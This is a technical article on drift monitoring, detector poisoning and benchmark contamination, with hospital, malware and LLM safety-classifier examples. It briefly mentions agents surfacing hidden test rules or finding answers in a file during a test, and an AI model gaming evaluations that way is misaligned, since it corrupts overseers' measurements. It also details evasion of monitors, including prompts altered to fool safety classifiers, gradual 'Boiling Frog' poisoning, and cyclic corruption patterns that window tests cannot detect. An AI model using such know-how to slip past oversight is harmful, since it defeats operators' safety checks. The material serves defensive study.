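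Comparing every pair of samples becomes slow for large batches, so engineers often use an approximation called random Fourier features. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), the approximate and exact versions agreed in all three tests on synthetic embeddings. Both raised an alarm for mild and severe drift, and neither did when there was no drift.

### Changes that no single feature shows

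Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that running the KS test one feature at a time can miss changes in how features are related. Suppose a hospital gets half of its images from each of two scanners, and 10% of each scanner's images are labelled "pneumonia". A fault then lowers the figure to 5% for one scanner and raises it to 15% for the other. Each scanner still supplies half of the images, and 10% of all images are still labelled "pneumonia", so separate tests of the scanner and label columns would not detect the change.

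In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested drift detection methods on 20 artificial data streams from five families. The inputs kept the same distribution, but their relationship to the label changed. PSI and three similar single-feature measures missed the change in four families, and detected it in the fifth only because of a flaw in the program that generated the data. KS tests on every column, including the label, missed it in two families. MMD and the other tests that combined columns detected it in all five.

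Most of the researchers work at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and they also tried the tests on 137.5 million rows of its recommendation data with artificial labels. When they flipped 5% to 10% of the labels over a whole run, approximate MMD raised an alarm in 80.4% of the affected segments and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. In weaker versions, they flipped 0.29% to 0.57%. The average detection rate over all the runs was 40.2%, which implies that the test caught almost nothing in the weaker ones. The share of false labels in the hospital example is even smaller, at 0.025% (31 in a batch of 125,000).

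The KS tests failed on the retail data because some columns contained identification numbers. These numbers differed between the reference rows and every later segment, so the tests raised an alarm every time. Removing such columns would be an obvious precaution.

Pullu and colleagues also repeated an older benchmark on small images. Pixel-by-pixel KS tests typically needed 50 images to detect added noise when every image had it, 200 when half did, and 10,000 when a tenth did.

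MMD can also do worse than simpler tests. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 200 census records a day, each with 14 features, and gradually raised people's ages over ten days. The table shows the share of those days on which each method raised an alarm. The last method trains a classifier to tell new records from reference ones and raises an alarm if it does so well enough.

| Final increase in age | KS | PSI | MMD | Classifier |
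|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 68% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 years | 86% | 74% | 0% | 28% |
| 20 years | 90% | 84% | 0% | 46% |

Singh attributes MMD's failure to the default kernel settings. A change in one feature is easy to miss among 13 that stay the same, so an operator has good reason to run both kinds of test.

### Watching the error rate

If true answers arrive, engineers can check directly whether the model is getting worse. Three widely used methods do this.

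The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's running error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i) after i cases. It stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest, and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. If the model got 10% of the first 10,000 cases wrong, the alarm would come at an error rate of about 10.6%. But p averages over all the cases so far, so if the true error rate then rose to 12%, the alarm would take about 4,800 more cases.

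The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) was designed to detect gradual change. It measures the number of cases between consecutive errors, since errors get closer together as a model deteriorates. It adds two standard deviations to the average gap and signals drift when the result falls below 90% of its highest value so far.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it at many points. If the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN signals drift and discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. ADWIN can also track signals that need no labels, such as the model's confidence.

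All three need the true answers to measure errors. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) describe performance-based methods as more reliable than tests on the data, but they chose data tests because malware analysts generally lack the true answers. Corruption adds another difficulty, because a wrong reading will count as correct if a radiologist has filed it as the diagnosis.

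An operator with few true answers can supplement them with labels from a second model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a small question-answering model that began to receive questions it could not answer. The extra labels significantly shortened the average time to an alarm. A more accurate labelling model also gave a tighter statistical bound on the question-answering model's performance.

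### Setting the alarm threshold

A hospital that runs 20 independent monitors every day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect an average of one false alarm a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may soon stop checking alarms at all.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of monitors. Each of the 20 monitors would then have a rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day would be at most 5%. The correction also reduces power. For a signal with normally distributed noise, the alarm threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard deviations. A monitor would detect a shift of 2.8 standard deviations 80% of the time without the correction, but only 41% of the time with it. To restore 80% power, the hospital would need almost twice as much data in each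 batch.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* proposes it for monitoring many features. Engineers sort the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k × 0.05/20, and flag the first k features. If the five smallest values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.012, Bonferroni flags only the first feature, because its cut-off is 0.0025. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all five, because the fifth value is below its cut-off of 0.0125. The procedure helps most when a change affects several features, and much less when corruption affects only one.

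A conventional threshold can raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. In Singh's experiment, PSI with a cut-off of 0.2 raised false alarms on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records, and on 29 days with 100 records. With 200 records, the average fell to 1.6 days, and with 300 or more there were none. Small batches did so badly because chance alone produces a high PSI. By the chi-squared correction, the average is about 9/50, or 0.18, for a batch of 50 with ten bands and a large reference set.

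Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for the KS test and MMD, but the detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without it. An uncorrected 5% test on a single feature should average 1.5 false alarm days in 30. The supposedly uncorrected KS test averaged at most 0.4, so it may already have included a correction.

Engineers can set alarm thresholds by running the whole monitor on clean data instead of relying on formulas. *SHIFT-JEV* sets every threshold so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift raise a false alarm. This accounts for repeated checks and overlapping windows, but only for streams as long as the simulated ones. Methods called e-detectors instead control the average time before a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* explains that a threshold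 of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations before the first false alarm.

### Results on language-model inputs

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared drift tests on four classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to get around safety rules. A KS test compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with reference scores from the start of the stream.

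The test raised an alarm in all 800 runs, and Leong counts 86.8% of them as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change, or the test also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 40 prompts after the change. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

MMD on the classifiers' embeddings detected the change in all 120 streams tested, with false alarm rates of 0% to 10%. But these changes were easy to detect, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were not. The MMD test also began with a window full of new prompts, so its speed is not comparable to the KS test's.

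Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation based on one classifier's scores, the KS test detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when 20% or more of the prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time, reached that detection rate at only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to raise the alarm.

Ordinary variety in the prompts also caused false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold using a sample of the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore calibrate on real traffic, though if that traffic is already corrupted, the monitor will treat the corruption as normal.

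A monitor that watches a model's own scores can also miss inputs altered to fool that model. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts altered to make one classifier rate them as safe. Their scores resembled those of harmless prompts, and the monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

Embeddings do seem to help with text. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) compared them with word counts weighted by rarity. The score was the average of how often the detector located a real change and how often it raised no alarm in an unchanged conversation. Embeddings scored 0.715 and word counts 0.581, but even with embeddings, the detector raised a false alarm in 35% of unchanged conversations.

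### When accuracy looks fine but the threshold has moved

Operators often summarise a classifier with AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three harmless files score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every malicious file scores above 0.7, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. If all the scores rise by 0.25, AUC is still perfect, but the harmless file that scored 0.3 now triggers an alarm.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found this kind of failure in real malware data. Canale trained a classifier on three months of the Bodmas collection, set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and tested it on each of the next eleven months. The table shows the results for six of those months.

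| Month | AUC | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged | Share of malware from new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 1.8% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 2.3% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 11.9% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 18.1% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 11.7% |

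AUC never fell below 0.9986, but in February the classifier flagged six times as many harmless files as intended. Retraining every month kept the false alarm rate between 0.03% and 0.19%, except in January, when it was 0.34%. On another collection, SOREL-20M, a different classifier's performance barely changed over four months, and it caught between 99.85% and 99.96% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

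Canale concludes that operators should watch the threshold's alert rate as well as AUC. The alert rate is also easier to obtain than AUC, which requires knowing which files are malware. But the alert rate can rise because more malware is arriving, so operators still need to check a sample of the flagged files.

The alert rate would not have revealed that the classifier was missing more malware. In July, the classifier flagged fewer harmless files than intended, but it missed 3.8% of malware, up from 1.4% in February. New families made up 18.1% of the malware, and the classifier caught 94% of their files, so they account for only about 1.1 points of the 3.8%. The other 2.7 points came from families it already knew. To notice the loss, an operator would have needed recent files from both old and new families that analysts had confirmed as malware.

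## Catching change that comes in small steps

A drift test usually compares each new batch with the reference data without considering the results from earlier batches. Slow corruption can stay below the alarm threshold in every comparison. Whether a monitor catches it depends mainly on its reference data and whether it combines evidence across batches.

### One small shift, several references

Suppose the hospital network measures the brightness of 1,000 X-rays a week, on a scale where clean images have a known mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Starting in week 1, a failing component raises the mean by 0.01 every week. Nobody would notice such a small change by looking at the images.

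The average of 1,000 images varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The engineers divide a difference by the standard deviation it would have by chance to get a z-score, and they investigate if z exceeds 3.

If they compare each week with the one before, both averages vary by chance, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(2/1,000), or 0.045. The expected z is 0.01/0.045, or about 0.22, every week. This check would raise an alarm about once in seven years, compared with once in 14 years if nothing were changing, even though the mean would move by half a standard deviation in one year.

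With the known clean mean as a fixed reference, the expected z in week t is 0.01 × t/0.032, or about 0.32 × t. It reaches 2.85 in week 9 and 3.16 in week 10.

Options in between include a sliding reference that lags by more than one week and a growing reference that averages all the data so far.

| Reference | Expected z in week 10 | When expected z passes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous week | 0.22 | Never |
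| Ten weeks earlier | 2.24 | Never |
| Average of all earlier weeks, from week 1 | 1.50 | Week 20 |
| Known clean mean | 3.16 | Week 10 |

A sliding reference that lagged by 14 weeks would catch this shift, since its expected z would level off at 3.13. But a shift half as fast would never reach the threshold. A growing reference eventually catches a steady shift, but here it takes twice as long as a fixed reference because it absorbs some of the corruption.

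### Adding up the evidence

E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. Each week, engineers take the z-score against a fixed reference, subtract an allowance k, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k).

They raise an alarm when S passes a limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary chance variation from building up. The table uses the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5 and assumes that z equals its expected value every week.

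| Week | z | z minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5.54 |

CUSUM therefore fires in week 7, three weeks before the simple comparison with the same fixed reference. In practice the gap is smaller, because chance can push z over 3 before week 10. The simple comparison has a 42% chance of firing by the end of week 7, and CUSUM has roughly a 70% chance. CUSUM would also raise fewer false alarms on clean data, with one about every 940 weeks on average, compared with one every 740 weeks for the simple comparison. Both false-alarm rates cover only upward shifts, and engineers would run a second total to catch downward ones.

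CUSUM helps much more when a shift is small but permanent. If the brightness settled 0.03 above normal, the expected z would be 0.95 every week. The simple comparison would take about 50 weeks on average to raise an alarm, and CUSUM about 11.

CUSUM still needs a fixed reference. If engineers ran it on week-to-week comparisons, the expected z of 0.22 would be less than the allowance, so the total would keep falling back to zero. The reference also has to be accurate, because CUSUM adds up errors in it along with real changes. If the hospital had estimated the clean mean from a single week of 1,000 images, an error of 0.03 would be ordinary, and it could trigger an alarm in about 11 weeks even without drift.

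CUSUM would detect the deteriorating labelling tool in about the third quarter. It would not help with the 250 false labels spread over eight quarters, because they shift each quarter's count by only 0.3 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance. Even if engineers pooled all eight quarters, the shortfall would be only 0.83 standard deviations. Adding up evidence works when corruption grows or when there is enough of it, so it may miss a small, constant amount in a large dataset.

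### Detectors that relearn what is normal

Many anomaly detectors retrain regularly to keep up with legitimate changes. This gives an attacker a way to change what the detector treats as normal.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this problem on Abilene, an American research network, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). The detector looked for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explained most of the variation in traffic across the network's links, and flagged traffic that did not fit them.

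With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. It missed 24% when an attacker added an average of 10% more traffic along one route for a week. In a "Boiling Frog" attack, the traffic grew by 5% a week, and the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks. Letting PCA use more patterns did not help.

In the multi-week attacks, the researchers removed whatever the detector had flagged before they retrained it. This offered little protection, because each week's slightly corrupted detector filtered the training data for the next. When the added traffic grew by 15% a week, the detector rejected much of it at first, but after about a month it was too contaminated to keep rejecting as much.

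*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) introduced a defence that modifies PCA. Ordinary PCA looks for patterns with high variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. Antidote instead measures spread with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values barely affect, and it also sets its alarm threshold differently. In simulations where the added traffic grew by 2% a week, ordinary PCA missed more than half of the attacks after ten weeks, while Antidote missed fewer than 20%. At 5% or 15% a week, Antidote's miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because it rejected more of the added traffic as the amount grew.

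These simulations were easier than real monitoring because the normal traffic had no long-term drift. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but it varied so much that PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack.

The amount of old data that a detector keeps also affects how easily someone can shift it. Suppose a detector accepts any record within a distance R of the average of its past records, then includes the new record in the average. If it already has n records, the next one can move the average by at most R/(n + 1). Moving the average by a distance d therefore takes at least about

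n × (e^(d/R) − 1)

records. With 1,000 original records, an attacker would need about 1,700 to move the average by R and 19,000 to move it by 3R. If each new record instead counts for a fixed 1/1,000 of the average, so that old ones gradually lose their influence, 1,000 and 3,000 are enough. Keeping everything is much safer, but it also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for detectors of this general kind. It concludes that poisoning can be effective against them if the attacker is unconstrained, but that suitable constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult. The conditions it analyses include limits on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the false positive rate.

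Later work on industrial systems looked more encouraging at first. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested autoencoders that monitored a small water treatment plant in Singapore. The plant's dataset contains 51 sensor and equipment readings per second from seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. The researchers chose ten attacks that faked sensor readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank would overflow. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, but they retrained it only on data that had not raised an alarm.

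They could hide only four of the ten attacks, and only after making them smaller. At full size, the false readings in these four went beyond the sensor's normal limits by 0.58 to 1.21 times its normal range. In the largest versions they could hide, the readings went beyond those limits by 0.35 to 0.55 times that range. One of the four smaller attacks was already below the alarm threshold before any poisoning.

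Simple changes to the detector then stopped all four attacks, even at a size of 0.25. For three of them, the researchers added two related sensors to the model, and for the fourth they halved the alarm threshold. Extra sensors help because physical laws connect their readings. A faked fall in the water level, for example, would conflict with readings showing that the flow into the tank hasn't changed. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the small number of parameters in their models may have helped too. An X-ray archive has fewer physical relationships between its data, so the result may not apply there.

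Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) largely overturned this reassuring result in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. They found that gradual poisoning could make most of the attacks they tested look normal. Lower alarm thresholds, longer input sequences and running two detectors in parallel made the poisoning harder.

### Drift that window comparisons cannot detect

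Comparing two windows of data can also fail when the samples are large and the training is uncontaminated. Hinder and colleagues proved a theorem that identifies exactly which changes a given set of window comparisons will miss, even with unlimited data.

Let f(t) be the probability that a record arriving at time t belongs to some category, such as "bright image labelled healthy". Suppose that records arrive at a steady rate and that the detector uses a measure, such as MMD with a suitable kernel, that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The detector misses the drift if and only if, for every possible category and every pair of windows W₁ and W₂ that it compares,

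average of f over W₁ = average of f over W₂.

This is because the detector compares the mixture of data in each window and so loses the order of records within it. The table shows what the theorem implies when the latest window has length l.

| Reference | Undetectable pattern | Example with a seven-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding, also of length l | Any cycle that repeats every l | A tool mislabels 14% of images every Monday and none on other days, so every window contains 2% |
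| Fixed | Any change within the reference period, followed by a cycle that repeats every l and has the same average as the reference | The error rate is 2% every day in the reference period, then 14% on Mondays and zero on other days |
| Growing | Any change within the initial reference period, followed by a constant level equal to its average | The error rate climbs from 1% to 3% in the initial period, then stays at 2% |

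The table contains no steady rise. The week-to-week check on X-ray brightness failed only because it had too few images. With about 180,000 images a week, its expected z would have reached 3. A detector that uses two sliding seven-day windows would never find the Monday errors, however much data it had.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 records. They compared windows of 100 records using MMD and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, which should be near zero if the detector works. The table gives the 10th to 90th percentile range of these p-values over 500 runs. The fixed and growing schemes started with a reference of 100 records.

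| Pattern in the stream | Fixed | Growing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 records | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Random for 100 records, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Random for 100 records, then repeating | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every case where the theorem implied a miss, the smallest p-value was far too high to raise an alarm. The remedy is to combine schemes, because a change then goes undetected only if all of them miss it. A sliding reference misses only cycles, and a growing one misses only changes that end at a constant level. A cycle that ends at a constant level must have been constant all along, so with unlimited data the two together would detect every drift.

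Combining a fixed and a sliding reference is less reliable. In the experiment, both missed the pattern that repeated every 100 records. The fixed scheme detected it when the researchers lengthened the reference to 150 records, which is not a whole number of cycles. Detection therefore depends on the length of each window as well as the type of reference.

The theorem also assumes that the windows move forward one record at a time. If engineers compare only complete weekly batches, any change within a week can go undetected if the weekly mixture stays the same. They could reduce this problem by also comparing days of the week, or by using a method that looks for change within a single window. Hinder and colleagues report that single-window methods are not vulnerable to these patterns. They also caution that the patterns may be numerically unstable, so a small disturbance could make one detectable.

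Engineers can use the same limitation to ignore legitimate cycles. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly flagged the leak when it used one-week windows, because every week contained the same mixture of days. A detector set up this way may also ignore corruption that follows the weekly cycle.

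### Gradual errors in a robot's sensors

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how fast a gradual change has to be before a monitor detects it. Hong corrupted the observations that simulated robots received as they moved, not the data they had trained on.

Hong ran four robots for up to 1,000 steps at a time, each with a world model that predicted the robot's next observation. The first 300 steps were clean, and then Hong added a growing error to the velocity readings. Three families of detector compared the world model's prediction errors with those from the clean steps. One used a z-score of the average error, one used the variance of the errors, and one flagged errors above a high percentile of the clean ones.

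For every robot and every family, the detection rate rose from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of drift speeds. The table gives this threshold for different settings of the z-score detector.

| Robot | Prediction error before drift | Threshold, in error added per step | Did the robot collapse before an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | No |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | Sometimes |
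| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | No |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | Yes |

A more accurate world model did not make drift easier to detect. Hopper's world model was the most accurate but had the highest threshold, and making the world models larger reduced their errors without noticeably changing the thresholds. An operator therefore can't infer a monitor's sensitivity from the model's accuracy, and would have to measure it by adding artificial drift.

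In Hong's interpretation, the monitor absorbs drift below the threshold as normal variation. But the length of the test probably matters too. The detectors used a fixed baseline, and the added error grew for at most 700 steps, so a slower drift might have crossed the same alarm limit if the robot had run longer. Similarly, the shift in X-ray brightness takes ten weeks to reach z = 3.

None of the detectors detected an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, even at the highest intensity. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative errors cancelling out. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the monitors used squared prediction errors, which are never negative. The comparison with steady drift was also uneven, because at an intensity of 0.01 the steady error could reach 7 by the end of the run, while the wave never exceeded 0.01. Still, at an intensity of 0.5, the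 wave peaked well above the total error at which the detectors caught steady drift under some settings, so size alone does not explain the failure.

Hopper, which has one leg, often fell over before the detector raised an alarm. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper also fell about half of the time with almost no drift, so drift did not cause every fall. Still, a monitor that is sensitive enough to detect drift can raise the alarm too late. Where a wrong output can do immediate harm, the operator needs another safeguard until the monitor has enough data.

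Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. CUSUM assumes that normal variation stays the same over time, but the variation in the world models' prediction errors changed.

### When to renew a fixed reference

Comparing each week's data with a fixed reference detects legitimate changes as well as corruption. If the hospital buys a new scanner that makes the average image 0.05 brighter, the expected z will be 1.58 every week, and CUSUM will raise an alarm after about five weeks. The alarm will continue until somebody changes the reference, and in the meantime it can hide a second, harmful change.

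Renewing the reference after every alarm would defeat its purpose. In the brightness example, CUSUM fires when the mean has risen by 0.07. If the engineers accept that level as normal, CUSUM will fire again about seven weeks later. They could approve seven small, apparently harmless changes in a year and move the reference by 0.49. Small losses in benchmark scores can add up across releases in the same way.

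A safer procedure would require evidence about the cause of the change and keep track of the total movement:

1. Keep the old reference in use and hold back the affected data from training while someone investigates. A quiet monitor is not enough evidence that data are clean, because that was the rule the Boiling Frog attack exploited.
2. Find a cause that predicts the details of the change. If a new scanner is responsible, the brightness should jump on the day it arrives, and only its images should be brighter. A gradual rise on every scanner would need another explanation.
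3. Have people outside the data pipeline check a random sample of the new records against original evidence. If 300 records contain no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To rule out the 0.025% rate of the false-label example, it would need about 12,000 records without an error.
4. Test a model trained with the new data on the trusted benchmark, including questions about any group of patients that the change might affect.
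5. Build the new reference only from data that passed these checks, and change as little as possible. The hospital could give the new scanner its own reference and leave the others alone.
6. Compare the new reference with the original as well as with the one it replaces. The hospital could set a limit in advance, such as a total movement of 0.15, beyond which a more senior group has to approve the change.
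7. Require two people to approve the renewal, and record the cause, the evidence and the size of the change. Neither of them should be able to alter the incoming data.
8. Run the old and new references side by side for several weeks, then archive the old one where the training pipeline cannot overwrite it. Start a new CUSUM total for the new reference, but keep the long-term comparison with the original.

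The third step will probably be the most expensive, and a small hospital may not be able to check 12,000 images. It could check a few hundred and accept that the new reference might contain rare false labels, as long as nobody later treats it as proof that the data were clean.

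## Building a benchmark that the corruption cannot reach

Drift monitors measure the data, so they can't show whether a model's answers have become worse. A benchmark can, as long as whatever corrupted the model did not also alter the test. An operator can trust a benchmark if it meets four conditions: people have verified the answers outside the data pipeline, the questions do not overlap with the training data, few people can see or change the questions, and stored hashes reveal any tampering. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and editing the file changes the code.

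### How each condition fails

| Condition | How it can fail | What the scores would show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | The hospital takes the "correct" diagnoses from the archive that supplies its training data | The score holds steady or rises as the model learns the archive's errors |
| No overlap | Test images enter a training batch | The score holds steady or rises, but the model does worse on new questions |
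| Restricted access | Engineers keep adjusting the model to suit the test, or an attacker learns which cases to leave alone | The score looks good, but checks on real patients find more errors |
| Stored hashes | Someone edits an answer and nobody compares the hashes | An archived copy of an old model gets a different score from last time |

A benchmark that takes its answers from the archive can score a corrupted model above an accurate one. Suppose a test contains 500 X-rays of pneumonia, and the archive wrongly labels 25 of them "healthy". A model that reads all 500 correctly will score 95%, while one that has learned the archive's errors will score 100%. To prevent this, two radiologists could read each image without seeing the filed diagnosis or the model's reading, and use laboratory results to settle disagreements.

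NIST lists control over test data among the capabilities of poisoning attackers, which is one reason to restrict access to that data. An operator's staff can also spoil a test accidentally. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that when developers keep trying to improve a benchmark score, they end up selecting methods that suit that benchmark. The hospital could reduce this risk by showing its engineers the scores but not the questions.

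A hash offers little protection if it is stored beside the benchmark, because anyone who edits the file can replace the hash too. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, also recommends digitally signing the original data and having whoever makes a later change sign the revision. Neither hashes nor signatures show that the benchmark's answers were right to begin with.

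The grading program needs the same protection. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fault in a widely used grading program gave a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. An operator can catch such a fault by grading the reference answers before every run. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, identifies each release by hashes of its tasks and by the versions of its code, websites and system images. Its developers publish any correction as a new release and advise comparing scores only within one release.

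### How leaked questions hide corruption

Contamination is the leaking of test questions or answers into training data. If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the questions and has accuracy a on the rest, then

score = m + (1 − m) × a.

Suppose the first version of a model has memorized none of the questions and scores 90%. Over two years, corruption lowers its real accuracy to 84%, but 40% of the questions leak into its training data and it learns their answers. It now scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.84, or 90.4%, so it seems to have improved slightly. If the same questions had leaked before the first version, the score would have fallen from 94% to 90.4%, a drop of only 3.6 points when real accuracy fell by six.

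The hospital could easily cause such a leak itself, since its test images probably came from the archive it trains on. Excluding files with matching hashes would not be enough, because resaving an image with different compression changes its hash. Excluding every record of the benchmark's patients from the training data would be safer.

### How much contamination researchers have found

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, meaning models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test question as leaked only if it was absent from the input and the model wrote it out in full with the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

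| Model | Leaked from HumanEval (coding) | Leaked from GSM8K (arithmetic) | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But it might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, so the detected leaks added at most 16.6 points to its average. The method also misses questions that a model has learned but does not reproduce exactly.

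Agents can also reveal leaks by stating hidden test rules that the task never gave them. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach and did not specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checked. An automatic judge found that the model stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi-K3.

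Controlled experiments measure the effect on scores more directly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a small language model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The other was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks and averaged 53.3%.

Operators often check for contamination by rewording the questions, because a model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions. Schaeffer and colleagues found strong support for this in models of up to 344 million parameters. With few copies of the test in the training data, scores stayed near the uncontaminated level, but they jumped at around 100 copies. The gain disappeared when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Making the models choose words more randomly also removed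 much of the gain.

Unlike Schaeffer, Singh (2026) found in *LeakScale* that leaked facts still raised scores when questions were reworded. Singh wrote multiple-choice programming tasks whose answers depended on private facts that a model could not work out, and tested two versions of the model on each task, only one of which had trained on the relevant fact. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 on the reworded ones. The results may differ because Singh's models had learned a short fact, while Schaeffer's had memorised long solutions word for word. A stable score on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

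A lower score on reworded questions does not prove a leak either, because rewording can make a question harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that scores fell by an average of 7 points across six models, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics, when researchers replaced direct wording with indirect references. It also reports contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and in 66.7% of those on philosophy. But the sample had only about nine questions for each of 57 subjects, so the figures for single subjects are very rough.

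Publishing benchmark questions does not always lead to contamination. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, has public and private questions. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two sets correlated at about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public set.

### What a private test leaves open

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping a test private prevents only one of five kinds of contamination. The examples below apply the paper's categories to a hospital.

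| Kind | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A test image enters a training batch | Keep the test out of the archive |
| Derivative | The question is private, but the case report behind it enters training | Track the sources of each question |
| Temporal | A question asks who will develop a disease, and the training data already record the outcome | Ask about outcomes that were unknown when training ended |
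| Distributional | A new question follows a pattern the model has practised many times | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, then compare scores |
| Acquired | An AI agent finds the diagnosis in the patient's file during the test | Isolate the test and review the agent's actions |

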